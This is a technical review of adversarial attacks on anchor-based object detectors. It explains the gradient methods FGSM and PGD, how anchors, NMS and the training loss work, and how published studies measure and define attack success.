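# Adversarial attacks on anchor-based object detectors, and how they differ from attacks on image classifiers

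## How an anchor-based detector turns an image into boxes, and what an adversarial example is

An object detector is a computer vision model that draws a rectangular box around each object in an image and names its class, such as person, bicycle or stop sign. Self-driving cars, surveillance cameras and medical imaging systems use object detectors. An adversarial attack on a detector is a deliberate change to the image, often too small for a person to notice, that makes the detector produce wrong boxes or class names.

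Given a photograph of a person riding a bicycle, a detector called SSD300 finds both the person and the bicycle. In *TOG*, Chow, Liu and colleagues (2020) added a pattern to the photograph that changed no colour value by more than 0.031 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 8 of the 255 steps in an ordinary digital image, and SSD300 then found nothing. A second pattern under the same limit made it cover the picture with high-confidence boxes around objects that do not exist. On another image, a third pattern made a detector label a stop sign as an umbrella. Over the 4,952 test photographs of PASCAL VOC, a standard collection with 20 classes of object, the attack that makes objects vanish cut the accuracy score of one YOLOv3 detector from 83.43% to 0.31%.

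SSD and YOLOv3 are old models, and the attackers had full access to them, but Winter, Martini and colleagues (2026) still call detectors highly vulnerable in *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness and Adversarial Training Strategies for Object Detection*. SSD and YOLOv3 are anchor-based, which means they find objects by scoring and adjusting thousands of preset boxes. Starting with a simpler kind of model makes it easier to see how a faint pattern can disrupt that process.

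### Adversarial examples on a classifier

An image classifier gives one label to a whole image. Engineers train it by adjusting its weights θ to lower a loss L(θ, x, y), a number that is large when the model's answer for image x is far from the true label y. An attacker leaves the weights alone and adjusts the image to raise the same number:

maximise L(θ, x + δ, y) over δ, subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

Here δ is the perturbation, the change added to the pixels, and x + δ is the adversarial example. The L∞ norm, ‖δ‖∞, is the largest change to any single pixel value, and ε, the perturbation budget, is its upper limit. Winter and colleagues describe this norm as the most common. An attacker who wants a particular wrong label also lowers the loss for that label.

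The quickest way to attack the problem is the fast gradient sign method, which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) introduced in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. The gradient of the loss with respect to the image gives, for every pixel value, the direction that raises the loss and how steeply it does so. The method discards the steepness, keeps the direction, and moves every value by the full budget in one step:

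x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x, y))

With ε = 0.007, about the smallest step that an 8-bit image can record, this changed the label that GoogLeNet, a leading classifier of the time, gave to a photograph. Goodfellow and colleagues also attacked a very simple model, a logistic regression trained to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. Its error rate rose from 1.6% to 99% at ε = 0.25, a visible change that still leaves the digits easy for people to read.

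Goodfellow and colleagues attribute the effect of such small changes mostly to the way they add up across many inputs. Suppose part of a model computes a weighted sum of its inputs. If each input moves by ε in the direction of its own weight's sign, every change increases the sum. With n inputs and weights of average size m, the sum shifts by εmn. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 input values, so if m is 0.01 and ε is 0.007, the sum moves by about 10.5. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel, and would typically move the sum by about 0.03. This is also why random noise is a poor substitute for an attack. A network that Goodfellow and colleagues trained on images with random noise of the same size as the attack still misread 86.2% of gradient-sign examples, compared with 89.4% for one trained without noise.

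Goodfellow and colleagues also argued that neural networks are vulnerable because they behave almost linearly, a claim that has held up less well. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested it directly on networks made of many linear pieces joined together. An image and its gradient-sign version lay on different pieces, and the path between them crossed more joins than a path in a random direction. *Towards Explaining Adversarial Examples Phenomenon in Artificial Neural Networks* (2021) reviews rival accounts. An early one placed adversarial examples in rare, isolated pockets of the input space, but later work found them in dense regions. Another attributes them to features that do predict the label but that a slight change can flip. The weighted-sum argument still holds, since it needs only a gradient that stays roughly useful over a distance of ε, but it does not fully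 explain why deep networks are vulnerable.

If the loss really were linear within the budget, one full step would reach its maximum and further steps would gain nothing. In practice further steps gain a good deal. Projected gradient descent, or PGD, takes many small steps and recomputes the gradient after each:

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, xₜ, y)) )

The step size α is smaller than ε, and the projection Π moves any pixel value that is more than ε from the original back to that limit. Chow and colleagues used this method on detectors, with ten steps of α = 0.008 and ε = 0.031. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) argued for PGD as the standard test. They restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. From this they conjectured that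 no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better. Their evidence comes from classifiers of small images, and a detector's loss adds up terms from thousands of boxes, so the conjecture may not hold for detectors.

Computing a gradient requires the model's weights, which a white-box attacker has. A black-box attacker, who lacks them, can either send the model images and observe its outputs, or compute the perturbation on a different model whose weights are available (the surrogate) and use it against the target model (the victim). If the perturbation works on the victim, it has transferred. A grey-box attacker has partial knowledge of the model, and might know the architecture but not the weights. Papers do not always use these terms in the same way. For example, Chow and colleagues call one of their attacks black-box because it adds a ready-made pattern to any incoming image without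 further computation. But they made that pattern on the victim itself, in one case over eight hours, so the attack is white-box in the usual sense.

### From pixels to candidate boxes

An image classifier outputs one label per image, but an object detector has to report every object, and the number of objects varies. This is awkward for a neural network with a fixed output layout. Anchor-based detectors handle it by always making a prediction for each box in the same long list of preset boxes, called anchor boxes, and then discarding nearly all of them in later steps.

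Ren, He and colleagues (2015) introduced anchors in *Faster R-CNN*, which is still the standard example of an anchor-based detector. The image first passes through the backbone, a convolutional network already trained as a classifier. The backbone outputs a feature map, a coarse grid with a list of numbers at each position describing the image around it. For an image of 1000 by 600 pixels, the grid has about 60 by 40 positions, spaced 16 pixels apart. The numbers at each position depend on a wide area of the image, 228 pixels across in the larger of the paper's two backbones.

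Each position has nine anchors, in three sizes (the areas of squares 128, 256 and 512 pixels on a side) and three shapes (square, tall and wide). A 60 × 40 grid of positions therefore has 21,600 anchors, which are in the same places for every image. Neighboring positions use overlapping windows of the image, which matters for attacks because changing one pixel can affect the predictions for many anchors. If each window is 228 pixels wide and the positions are 16 pixels apart, a pixel far from the image's edges falls within the windows of roughly 200 positions, which have about 1,800 anchors.

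For each anchor, an anchor-based detector predicts three kinds of output:

- an objectness score, for whether the box holds any object at all;
- class scores, for what the object is;
- four offsets, which move and resize the anchor to fit the object.

Some detectors, such as SSD and RetinaNet, have no separate objectness score and use the class scores to decide whether a box is background.

The offsets are relative to the anchor's own size. In Faster R-CNN, an anchor with centre (xₐ, yₐ), width wₐ and height hₐ becomes a box with

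x = xₐ + tₓ · wₐ,  y = yₐ + t_y · hₐ,  w = wₐ · exp(t_w),  h = hₐ · exp(t_h)

Suppose the anchor is 128 pixels square with its centre at (300, 200), and the network outputs 0.25, −0.125, 0.405 and 0. The centre moves right by 0.25 × 128 = 32 pixels and up by 16, to (332, 184). The width becomes 128 × e^0.405 ≈ 128 × 1.5 = 192 pixels, and the height stays at 128. Because of the exponential, a small error in a size output multiplies the box's width or height. Raising 0.405 by 0.1, for example, makes the box about 20 pixels wider.

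*YOLOv3* (Redmon and Farhadi, 2018) instead passes the two position outputs through a sigmoid, a function whose value always lies between 0 and 1, and measures the result from the corner of the grid cell. The centre of a candidate box therefore always stays inside its cell, whatever the image. Redmon and Farhadi also tried offsets without this limit and found training less stable.

YOLOv3 also makes its predictions on three grids instead of one, so as to catch objects of different sizes. As *YOLOv1 to YOLOv10* (2024) sets out, an input of 416 by 416 pixels gives grids of 13 × 13, 26 × 26 and 52 × 52, with three anchors at every position. The number of candidates is

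(13² + 26² + 52²) × 3 = (169 + 676 + 2,704) × 3 = 10,647

On COCO, a benchmark with 80 classes of everyday objects, the detector outputs 85 numbers for each candidate: four for the box, one for objectness and 80 for the classes. The total is just over 900,000 numbers per image, most of them for areas of empty background.

### How the detector learns which anchors matter

Training assigns anchors to objects based on intersection over union (IoU), the area two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. Suppose an object fills a box 100 pixels square, and an anchor of the same size is shifted 20 pixels to the right. The two boxes share 80 × 100 = 8,000 square pixels and together cover 10,000 + 10,000 − 8,000 = 12,000, so their IoU is 8,000 / 12,000, or about 0.67.

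In Faster R-CNN, an anchor counts as a match if its IoU with some object is above 0.7, and as background if its IoU with every object is below 0.3. Anything in between is ignored in training, including the anchor above. If that anchor were offset from the object by 10 pixels, its IoU would be 0.82 and it would match. At 60 pixels, its IoU would be 0.25 and it would be background. To give every object at least one match, the anchor that overlaps an object most always counts as a match, however low its IoU. YOLOv3 assigns only one anchor to each object. It ignores other anchors whose IoU with the object is above 0.5 and treats the rest as background.

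Winter and colleagues give a general form of the loss, with one term for each kind of output. The objectness term is the binary cross-entropy, which is −log(o) for an anchor that should hold an object and −log(1 − o) for one that should not, where o is the objectness score. For a real object, a score of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.11 and a score of 0.1 gives a loss of 2.3. The class term applies the same kind of penalty to the probability of the correct class. The position term is usually a smoothed absolute error on the four offsets, which grows quadratically for small errors and linearly for large ones.

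Only matched anchors contribute to the class and position parts of the loss. If an image contains three objects, YOLOv3's loss includes class and position terms for three of its 10,647 anchors, while nearly all the others contribute through objectness alone. An attack that simply increases the training loss instead of minimizing it has the same imbalance. Many attacks designed for detectors replace the training loss with one that targets more of the boxes, or different ones.

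### One stage or two

The two designs are similar up to this point but differ in what they do with the candidates next. One-stage detectors such as SSD, RetinaNet and YOLOv3 predict class and position for every anchor in a single pass, and those predictions are the final output after minor post-processing.

The first stage of a two-stage detector, the region proposal network (RPN), scores each anchor for objectness only and adjusts its position. The highest-scoring ones become proposals. Faster R-CNN typically reduces about 20,000 anchors to 300 proposals at test time. For each proposal, the second stage cuts the matching patch out of the feature map, classifies it and adjusts the box again. An object that the RPN misses never reaches the second stage, so the two-stage design has an extra point at which an attack can succeed.

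To justify the RPN's design, Ren and colleagues measured how much each of its outputs contributes. The objectness scores matter most when the detector keeps few proposals. With 100 proposals per image, a detector scored 55.1% on PASCAL VOC, but 44.6% when the 100 were chosen at random instead of by score. With 300 proposals, keeping the scores but replacing the adjusted boxes with the raw anchors lowered the result from 56.8% to 52.1%.

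### Thresholds, duplicates and gradients

A one-stage detector's single pass produces thousands of candidate boxes, many of them near-duplicates. A confidence threshold removes the weak ones. In YOLOv3, a box's confidence is its objectness multiplied by its highest class probability, so an attack can push a box below the threshold by lowering either. The user sets the threshold. *Fast Object Removal Attacks on Safety-Critical Video-based Perception Systems* (2026), a study of attacks that remove pedestrians from a detector's output, uses 0.20 for its Faster R-CNN.

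Non-maximum suppression (NMS) then removes duplicate boxes. It sorts the remaining boxes by score, keeps the highest, and deletes every other box whose IoU with it exceeds a set limit. It repeats this with the next-highest box that hasn't been deleted, until there are none left to check. Detectors usually run NMS separately for each class. The two boxes in the IoU example, 20 pixels apart, have an IoU of 0.67. If their scores are 0.9 and 0.8, NMS deletes the second box at a limit of 0.5 but keeps both at 0.7, the limit Faster R-CNN uses for its proposals.

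Anyone computing an attack mainly needs to know which of these steps let a gradient pass back to the pixels.

| Step | Does a gradient pass? |
|---|---|
| Backbone and output layers | Yes |
| Turning offsets into boxes | Yes |
| Matching anchors to objects | No, the match acts as a fixed label |
| Cutting out features for a proposal | Yes through the features, usually not through the proposal's coordinates |
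| Confidence threshold | No |
| NMS | No |

Thresholding and NMS each either keep a box or drop it, and an infinitesimal change to the image almost never changes that decision. The surviving boxes still have scores with gradients, but the decision to keep them has none. Attacks therefore tend to target the raw candidates, before any are removed, and even an attack aimed at NMS has to work by changing the scores and boxes that NMS takes as input.

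A change in the image alters the features inside a proposal and also shifts the proposal's edges, which changes which features the second stage receives. Ren and colleagues point out that a correct gradient would include both effects. Their joint training method leaves out the second because the cropping step they used had no usable derivative for it, and they found that this reduced accuracy only slightly. A white-box attack that runs on such code also gets an approximate gradient. The attacker has full access to the model, but the gradient calculation omits the effect of pixels on the proposal's edges.

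### Scoring a detector

A detector outputs a ranked list of boxes of varying quality, and mean average precision (mAP) reduces that list to one number. For example, a test set might contain two dogs, and the detector might return three boxes labelled "dog". The first box has a score of 0.9 and an IoU of 0.82 with one of the dogs. The second has a score of 0.7 but is drawn around a cushion. The third has a score of 0.6 and an IoU of 0.62 with the other dog.

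In this example, a detection counts as correct if its IoU is at least 0.5. Precision is the share of boxes that are correct, and recall is the share of dogs found, both calculated going down the list. After one box, precision is 1 and recall is ½. After three boxes, precision is ⅔ and recall is 1. Average precision is the area under the precision-recall curve, here ½ × 1 + ½ × ⅔ = 0.83. Averaging this over all classes gives mAP at a threshold of 0.5, often written AP50.

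COCO's version averages the same calculation over ten IoU thresholds from 0.50 to 0.95. The third box no longer counts as correct at thresholds above 0.62, nor the first at thresholds above 0.82, so the same three boxes now score 0.45. A published mAP, or the drop in mAP that an attack causes, means little without its thresholds.

Redmon and Farhadi complained that mAP depends only on how boxes rank within each class, which means it can miss some effects of an attack. Adding a hundred false dogs to the example, all with scores below 0.6, leaves the average precision at 0.83, because both real dogs come earlier in the list. Halving every score also leaves it unchanged, provided that the boxes stay above the confidence threshold. *Unleashing the Representational Power of Fourier Shapes for Attacking Infrared Object Detection* (2026) appears to report a real case, in which one setting of the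 attack lowered the detector's confidence by 0.78 but average precision by only 0.11. The same kind of attack lowered RetinaNet's average precision from 1.0 to 0.30 and Faster R-CNN's to 0.21, while two YOLO models showed only modest drops.

### Which detectors still use anchors

Most new detectors do not use anchors. FCOS predicts boxes directly from points on the feature map. DETR, a transformer-based detector, outputs a set of boxes without anchors or NMS, and its faster descendants include RT-DETR, D-FINE and RF-DETR. The YOLO family dropped anchors in YOLOv8 and the main versions since. The newest, YOLO26, also runs without NMS. *Ultralytics YOLO26* (Jocher, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) reports a COCO mAP of 40.9 to 57.5, depending on model size, whereas the highest YOLOv3 result from 2018 was 33.0. MLCommons (2026), which runs the MLPerf hardware benchmarks, announced in March that the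 anchor-free YOLO11 would replace RetinaNet in its tests for edge devices. Its reasons included RetinaNet's declining updates and use.

Attack research has moved away from anchor-based models much less. The pedestrian study mentioned above includes Faster R-CNN alongside YOLO26. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2026) uses YOLOv5, SSD and Faster R-CNN. Researchers presumably keep using these models partly because a new attack is easier to judge on the models that earlier attacks used. As a result, a good share of the evidence concerns detectors that fewer people now choose to deploy.

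A YOLO model's name doesn't always show whether it uses anchors. The original YOLOv3 and YOLOv5 are anchor-based, but according to Ultralytics' *YOLO Architecture Explained*, the company's main software package supplies YOLOv3u and YOLOv5u, which combine the old backbones with the anchor-free output layers of YOLOv8. Only the separate, older code repositories still hold the anchor-based originals. *ColorFD* (2026), an attack on aircraft detection in aerial images, states that it uses the "u" versions. A paper that says only "YOLOv3" may have tested either version, so a reader who wants to know whether anchors cause the weakness has to find out which.

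## Why most attack research has been on image classifiers

Researchers who attack object detectors often begin by noting that few others have done so. Li, Tian and colleagues (2018), in *Robust Adversarial Perturbation on Deep Proposal-based Models*, wrote that most existing perturbations targeted image classifiers. Liao, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Fast Local Attack*, knew of "only a few" attacks on detectors. Nguyen, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey and Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks in Object Detection*, called the research on detectors "relatively limited", and Winter and colleagues made much the same point in February 2026.

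All of these researchers work on detectors, and researchers commonly justify a paper by saying its subject has been neglected, so the claim needs more support than their word. A count of attack papers by task would settle it, but nobody seems to have published one. *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (Chattopadhyay, Basit and colleagues, 2025) offers indirect evidence. It lists ten earlier surveys of defences, all of which cover image classification and only one of which covers object detection. The list is incomplete, since it omits two surveys on detectors, from 2022 and 2023, that Nguyen and colleagues cite.

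Two broader surveys also reflect this focus on image classifiers. In *Adversarial Attacks of Vision Tasks in the Past 10 Years*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) build their account of traditional attacks around classification because they consider attacks on classifiers the most representative. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, Tekeste, Al-Hussaeni and colleagues (2026) acknowledge that the most active research areas, image classification and language processing, largely shaped their categories.

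Most research on faint changes to digital images seems to have targeted image classifiers, but most research on physical attacks seems not to have. Physical attacks alter something in front of the camera, for example with a sticker on a road sign or a pattern on a shirt. Of the 65 physical attacks in a table by Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 24 are against image classifiers and 33 are against detectors, or 40 with the seven listed under traffic signs.

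Most attack research has probably been on image classifiers because of what the researchers wanted to know. Chattopadhyay and colleagues note that the first adversarial examples were of interest as a property of neural networks. Researchers can study that property in a classifier, the simplest model that has it. They would need to defeat a detector if they wanted to hide a person from a surveillance camera. The usual explanations are more technical, and each is only partly convincing.

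### Labels, success and cost

A classifier gives one label, so an attacker has one loss to raise. Detectors are harder to attack mainly because many overlapping candidate boxes can report the same object, and an attack that misses some of them may achieve nothing. Li and colleagues argue that the difficulty comes from having to affect the location and size of each object as well as its label. But an attacker doesn't need to change all three, and the extra outputs give a detector more ways to fail. Of the 23 detector attacks that Nguyen and colleagues catalogue, 20 target the class scores, six of them exclusively, and only nine target the shape of the boxes.

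Winter and colleagues point out that an attack on a classifier either succeeds or fails, whereas a detector can miss an object, mislabel it or misplace its box. *Beyond Vulnerabilities* (Guo, Qian and colleagues, 2025) accordingly gives one main measure of success for classifiers and four for detectors. The contrast is less sharp than it looks, because researchers attacking a classifier also have to decide whether any wrong label counts or only a chosen one, and how large a perturbation to allow. Some questions about detectors also have a yes-or-no answer, such as whether a car's camera system still detects a particular pedestrian.

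The bigger problem is that detector researchers use "success rate" for different things. Suppose an attack erases four of the five objects in an image. This would be a failure under the definition used for DPAttack, which adds a thin pattern of altered pixels, because every box in the image must disappear. A measure that counts objects would give 80%. Liao and colleagues use "attack success ratio" for the share of mAP that the detector loses, which depends on the whole test set.

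Attacks on classifiers also take less computation, largely because the images are smaller. Each step of PGD needs one forward and one backward pass through either kind of model, and in a convolutional network the computation grows roughly in proportion to the number of pixels. With the same network, a 1000-by-600 image therefore takes about 12 times as much computation as a 224-by-224 image, and nearly 600 times as much as a 32-by-32 image from CIFAR-10, a popular test set for classifiers.

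Early attacks on detectors were fast enough to run on a full test set. Chow, Liu and colleagues (2020) timed several of them on Faster R-CNN in *Understanding Object Detection Through An Adversarial Lens*, a companion paper to *TOG*. TOG took 1.68 seconds per image, including detection, and an older attack, Dense Adversary Generation, took 7.99. At those speeds, the PASCAL VOC test set would take about 2.3 and 11 hours respectively. Computing time is a more plausible obstacle for recent work. Winter and colleagues timed three newer attacks at between 17 and 84 seconds per image, and at 84 seconds the same test set would take nearly five days. When Nguyen and colleagues tested 49 pairings of surrogate and victim models, they used only 500 images to save time.

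### Missing benchmarks and code that no longer runs

Classifier researchers have RobustBench, a public benchmark that ranks models by their accuracy under a standard set of attacks. Tekeste and colleagues call it a milestone in standardising evaluation. Detector researchers have had no equivalent, and often can't run one another's code.

Nguyen and colleagues tried to compare the 23 attacks in their catalogue. Twelve had public code, but the team could test only five. They rewrote one themselves and used a software library's version of another, so the original authors' code worked for just three. For the rest, the code was out of date or lacked adequate setup instructions, and writing to the authors didn't solve the problem.

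An attack can give very different results when it is reimplemented. In Chow and colleagues' tests, ten steps of the untargeted TOG attack, with a budget of 0.031, cut YOLOv3's mAP on COCO from 54.16% to 3.52%. Nguyen and colleagues rebuilt the attack from its published description and ran it for ten steps on another copy of YOLOv3. Their budget was larger, about 0.039, but mAP fell only from 52.8% to 21.7%. The rewritten attack, the different weights or some difference in the test set-up could be the cause, and the published figures aren't enough to tell which. The same perturbations can also affect two copies of a model very differently. Winter and colleagues found that TOG perturbations cut the mAP of the YOLOv3 supplied with TOG from 78.72% to 1.88%, but cut that of the YOLOv3 in MMDetection, a widely used library of detectors, only from 75.84% to 59.47%.

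Published results are hard to compare even when the code works. Two studies that name the same dataset may test on different images, because some use only a subset. Li and colleagues used 3,000 random images from COCO, and the OSFD attack was tested on 2,000 from VOC. Measures of perturbation size vary too. Winter and colleagues list 12 recent attacks, eight of which alter the whole image. Four of those eight use the L∞ norm, while the others use L2, L0 or measures of visual similarity.

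The meaning of the symbol ε varies between attacks. In EBAD, an attack that makes a detector mislabel objects, ε limits the total change to each pixel value. In CAA, which has a similar aim, it limits the change made at each step. OSFD with ε set to 5 produced changes of up to 7.

Imposing common rules can also distort comparisons between attacks. Nguyen and colleagues allowed every attack ten queries, or ten rounds of feedback from the detector, because they considered thousands impractical. Under this limit, DPatch, which trains a visible patch and originally used up to 200,000 rounds, lowered Faster R-CNN's mAP by only 6.37%. This result is little evidence of how well DPatch works when an attacker has time for many more rounds.

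The lack of common standards helps explain why detector research has progressed slowly, but not why classifiers initially got most of the attention. RobustBench, a benchmark for classifiers, dates from 2020, two years after Li and colleagues described the imbalance. It followed years of work on classifier attacks, so it is at least partly a result of that attention, and it may since have helped sustain it.

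One consequence is that Winter and colleagues' benchmark has no attack that makes objects vanish by altering the whole image. They wanted to include one but found no recent example with public code. Their comparison therefore leaves out failures in which a car's detector doesn't report a pedestrian.

### Whether classifier attacks apply to detectors

Chow and colleagues go further than calling detectors harder to attack. They argue that because a detector has to locate and classify many objects at once, attack techniques for classifiers "are not applicable" to it. Their own method is a good counterexample. The general form of TOG is

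xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ − α · sign(∇ₓ L\*(θ, xₜ, O\*)) )

where O\* is the list of objects that the attacker wants the detector to report, and L\* is a loss that falls as the output gets closer to that list. To make everything vanish, the attacker sets O\* to an empty list. Apart from the loss and the target, this is the PGD step used on classifiers, with a minus sign because the attacker is lowering the loss towards a chosen output.

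The optimiser used to attack classifiers can therefore be used on detectors too. Zhang and colleagues and Guo and colleagues both write attacks on vision models as a single optimisation problem, whatever the model's output. *DetectSec* (2022), an earlier evaluation that Nguyen and colleagues describe, ran 13 attacks on 18 detectors, and 11 of those attacks came from work on classifiers.

Adapting a classifier attack to a detector requires a new choice of which outputs to target. A classifier attack starts from a single output and its true label, whereas a detector attack has to select from thousands of candidates, and the obvious selection can fail. Liao and colleagues found this when they adapted PGD to CenterNet, an anchor-free detector that finds each object by its centre point. They first attacked only the points that CenterNet had reported, and changed the class at every one. CenterNet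 still found some of the same objects, because the perturbation had raised the scores of neighbouring points that had previously counted as background. These points now produced boxes with the correct class in nearly the same position. The attack worked only after Liao and colleagues added the neighbours to its targets.

Optimisers borrowed from work on classifiers can also have side effects. EBAD uses a version of PGD, and Nguyen and colleagues found that it lowered Faster R-CNN's mAP by 24.26% after one query but by 22.37% after ten. They also found that the average change per pixel value started near the limit of 10 and shrank to about 5 over later rounds. Their tentative explanation is that the borrowed method reduces classification accuracy rather than mAP. EBAD is designed to make detectors mislabel objects, so a smaller drop in mAP doesn't necessarily mean that the attack was less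 successful.

Chow and colleagues' statement is true of ready-made classifier code, which expects one label per image, but it is too strong as a claim about the techniques. Designing a detector attack takes extra work, but mostly on the loss and the targets.

### Why most detector attacks are for anchor-based models

Research on detectors has an imbalance of its own. Nguyen and colleagues record which types of detector each of their 23 attacks was for:

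| Type of detector | Number of attacks |
|---|---|
| One-stage anchor-based only | 5 |
| Two-stage anchor-based only | 5 |
| Both anchor-based types | 8 |
| Anchor-based and anchor-free | 5 |
| Anchor-free only | 0 |

The catalogue lists TOG as an attack on one-stage detectors, although Chow and colleagues also used it on Faster R-CNN, and it omits Liao and colleagues' attack on CenterNet. Correcting these mistakes would barely change the overall pattern.

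Timing explains much of the focus on anchor-based detectors. None of the 12 attacks published up to 2020 covers an anchor-free model, while five of the 11 published from 2021 to 2023 do. DETR appeared only in 2020, after eight of the 23 attacks had been published. Liao and colleagues observed in 2020 that anchor-based detectors had dominated the field because they performed better. Trained versions of Faster R-CNN, SSD and YOLOv3 were also freely available, which made anchor-based detectors the natural choice for anyone who needed a model's weights to compute gradients.

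Researchers stayed with the older models partly to compare new attacks with earlier ones, and not only for their public weights, which FCOS and DETR also had. When Chow and colleagues compared TOG with three earlier attacks, they had to use Faster R-CNN, because all three attacks relied on its region proposal network. Any later comparison with an attack that depends on one component has to use a detector that has that component.

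Newer attacks have been tested on a wider range of detectors. Of the 12 recent attacks that Winter and colleagues list, seven were tested on at least one detector with transformer components, though all 12 were still tested on a YOLO model or Faster R-CNN.

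## What counts as making a detector fail

Researchers differ over what counts as a successful attack on a detector. Let B be the set of boxes the detector reports for the original image, and B′ the set it reports for the attacked one. Five of the six usual kinds of failure are differences between B and B′. The sixth, delay, means the detector takes longer to run.

Telling these failures apart requires two limits on IoU. Bolya, Foley and colleagues (2020), in *TIDE*, a toolkit that sorts the ordinary mistakes of detectors, treat a box as well placed if its IoU with an object is at least 0.5, and as background if it is no more than 0.1. With these limits, an attack on an object whose original box is b can cause:

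- vanishing, if no box in B′ has an IoU with b above 0.1, leaving aside the boxes of neighbouring objects;
- mislabelling, if a box in B′ has an IoU with b of at least 0.5 but the wrong class, and no such box has the right class;
- misplacement, if the best box of the right class has an IoU with b between 0.1 and 0.5;
- fabrication, if B′ contains a new box whose IoU with every box in B is below 0.1;
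- untargeted error, if B′ differs from B in any of these ways and the attacker did not choose which;
- delay, if the detector takes longer to produce B′, even when B′ is identical to B.

Nguyen and colleagues class delay as an attack on availability and the others as attacks on integrity, but one attack can do both. *Phantom Sponges* (2022) floods NMS with extra boxes to slow the detector, while part of its loss rewards boxes that still match the original detections. Winter and colleagues list it under both delay and fabrication because the detector also reports objects that don't exist.

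The effect of an untargeted attack can vary from image to image. In examples from Chow and colleagues, the untargeted version of TOG made Faster R-CNN miss both cats in one photograph and report false objects in three others.

### Boxes near the limits

Suppose a detector draws a box 100 pixels square around a pedestrian, and an attack shifts the box sideways. Under mAP with an IoU threshold of 0.5, the detection still counts as correct after a shift of 33 pixels, because its IoU with the original box is 67/133, or 0.504. At 34 pixels, the IoU is 66/134, or 0.493, and the result counts as two errors, a missed pedestrian and a false detection. If the box had disappeared, only the miss would count, so by number of errors, a box shifted by about a third of its width is worse than no box.

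*You Cannot Easily Catch Me* (2021), a study of adversarial patches, counts an attack on box position as a success if the best box of the right class has an IoU below 0.5. One patch succeeded with an IoU of 0.4998. Two others succeeded by hiding the person from the detector altogether, so a success rate based on this rule combines misplaced boxes with missed detections.

Fabrication also has a borderline case, the duplicate box. If NMS fails to delete a second box around a real car, the detector reports that car twice but doesn't report a car where there is none. Bolya and colleagues put duplicates in a separate category, while Nguyen and colleagues count redundant boxes as fabrication.

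The kind of failure is also weak evidence of which part of the detector went wrong. *What's in the Black Box?* (2022), a study of objects that detectors miss without any attack, found that the errors TIDE labels as localisation errors mostly come from the part of the detector that scores classes. This can happen because, if the best-placed candidate for an object gets a poor score, a worse-placed neighbour can be output instead. ShiftAttack, which Winter and colleagues describe, exploits this by raising the scores of badly placed boxes.

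### What a success rate measures

Papers on vanishing and mislabelling often report an attack success rate, the share of attempts that pass the paper's own test.

Chow and colleagues use three tests, with an adjustable IoU threshold t. Their vanishing rate is the share of boxes in B that have no matching box in B′, where a match is a box of any class with an IoU of at least t. Their mislabelling rate is the share that have a match labelled with the wrong class the attacker chose. For fabrication, they count the images in which B′ has more boxes than B. One extra box is enough, but an image doesn't count if the attack hides three cars and adds three false ones.

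*Ensemble-based Blackbox Attacks on Dense Prediction* (EBAD; Cai, Tan and Asif, 2023) uses a looser test. The attack tries to relabel one randomly chosen object per image, and it succeeds if the detector outputs a box of the target class whose IoU with that object is above 0.3. This rule comes from *Context-Aware Transfer Attacks for Object Detection* (CAA, 2021), which rejects mAP because it covers every object in the image, while the attack targets only one. Both papers choose target classes that are absent from the original image, so that an object already there can't be counted as a success.

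As Winter and colleagues describe its success rate, ShiftAttack succeeds on an object when the detector reports no correct box for it but does report a badly placed box of the same class that still overlaps it by a required minimum. *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses the strictest test, which requires that no reported box overlap the person at all.

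The table applies the five tests to a single pedestrian that an attacker wants the detector to label as a car. It uses t = 0.5 and assumes that an IoU of 0.45 is enough overlap for ShiftAttack.

| Boxes after the attack | Vanishing rate | Mislabelling rate | EBAD | ShiftAttack | No overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Success | Failure | Failure | Failure | Success |
| "Person", IoU 0.45 | Success | Failure | Failure | Success | Failure |
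| "Car", IoU 0.4 | Success | Failure | Success | Failure | Failure |
| "Car", IoU 0.9, plus the original "person" | Failure | Success | Success | Failure | Failure |

A "car" box with an IoU of 0.4 counts as vanishing under Chow and colleagues' test and as mislabelling under EBAD's. The case in the last row can occur because NMS usually runs separately for each class, so it can keep both boxes. This counts as mislabelling under two of the tests, even though the detector still reports a person in the right place.

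Cao and colleagues chose their strict test because they expect a self-driving car to slow down even for a box that covers only part of a pedestrian. How much box position matters depends on the use. Bolya and colleagues point out that a doctor can correct the box around a tumour by hand, while a robot may fail to grasp an object if the box is slightly off.

The resulting measure, the practical attack success rate (PASR), is the share of images in which at least one person has no overlapping box. Cao and colleagues tested patches made with an earlier method, T-SEA. When they computed a patch on YOLOv2 and used it against YOLOv3, the ordinary success rate was 52.28% and PASR was 36.16%. With a patch computed on Faster R-CNN and used against YOLOv5, PASR was higher, at 47.15% against 41.05%. The gap between the two rates is not the share of successes that left an overlapping box, because the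 ordinary rate counts people and PASR counts images, so an image with five people gives the attack five chances to succeed. PASR can also miss a hidden pedestrian in a crowd, because the box around a detected person nearby may overlap the pedestrian's.

An attack's success also depends on the detector's confidence threshold. In one example in *Distortion-Aware Adversarial Attacks on Bounding Boxes of Object Detectors* (2024), a detector with a threshold of 0.50 found nothing in the attacked image, while at 0.25 it still found the objects, though inaccurately. *To Make Yourself Invisible with Adversarial Semantic Contours* (2023), which describes a vanishing attack called ASC, uses a threshold of 0.3 for two of its nine detectors and 0.5 for the other seven.

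The ASC paper reports the share of target objects that the detector still finds, so a lower figure is better for the attacker. For people in COCO images, the strongest version of the attack cut YOLOv3's figure from 92.1% to 0.1%. Subtracting the final figure from 100% would overstate the attack's success, since YOLOv3 missed 7.9% of the people before the attack. Chow and colleagues avoid this problem by starting from the boxes in B, but their method counts it as a success if the attack removes a false detection in B.

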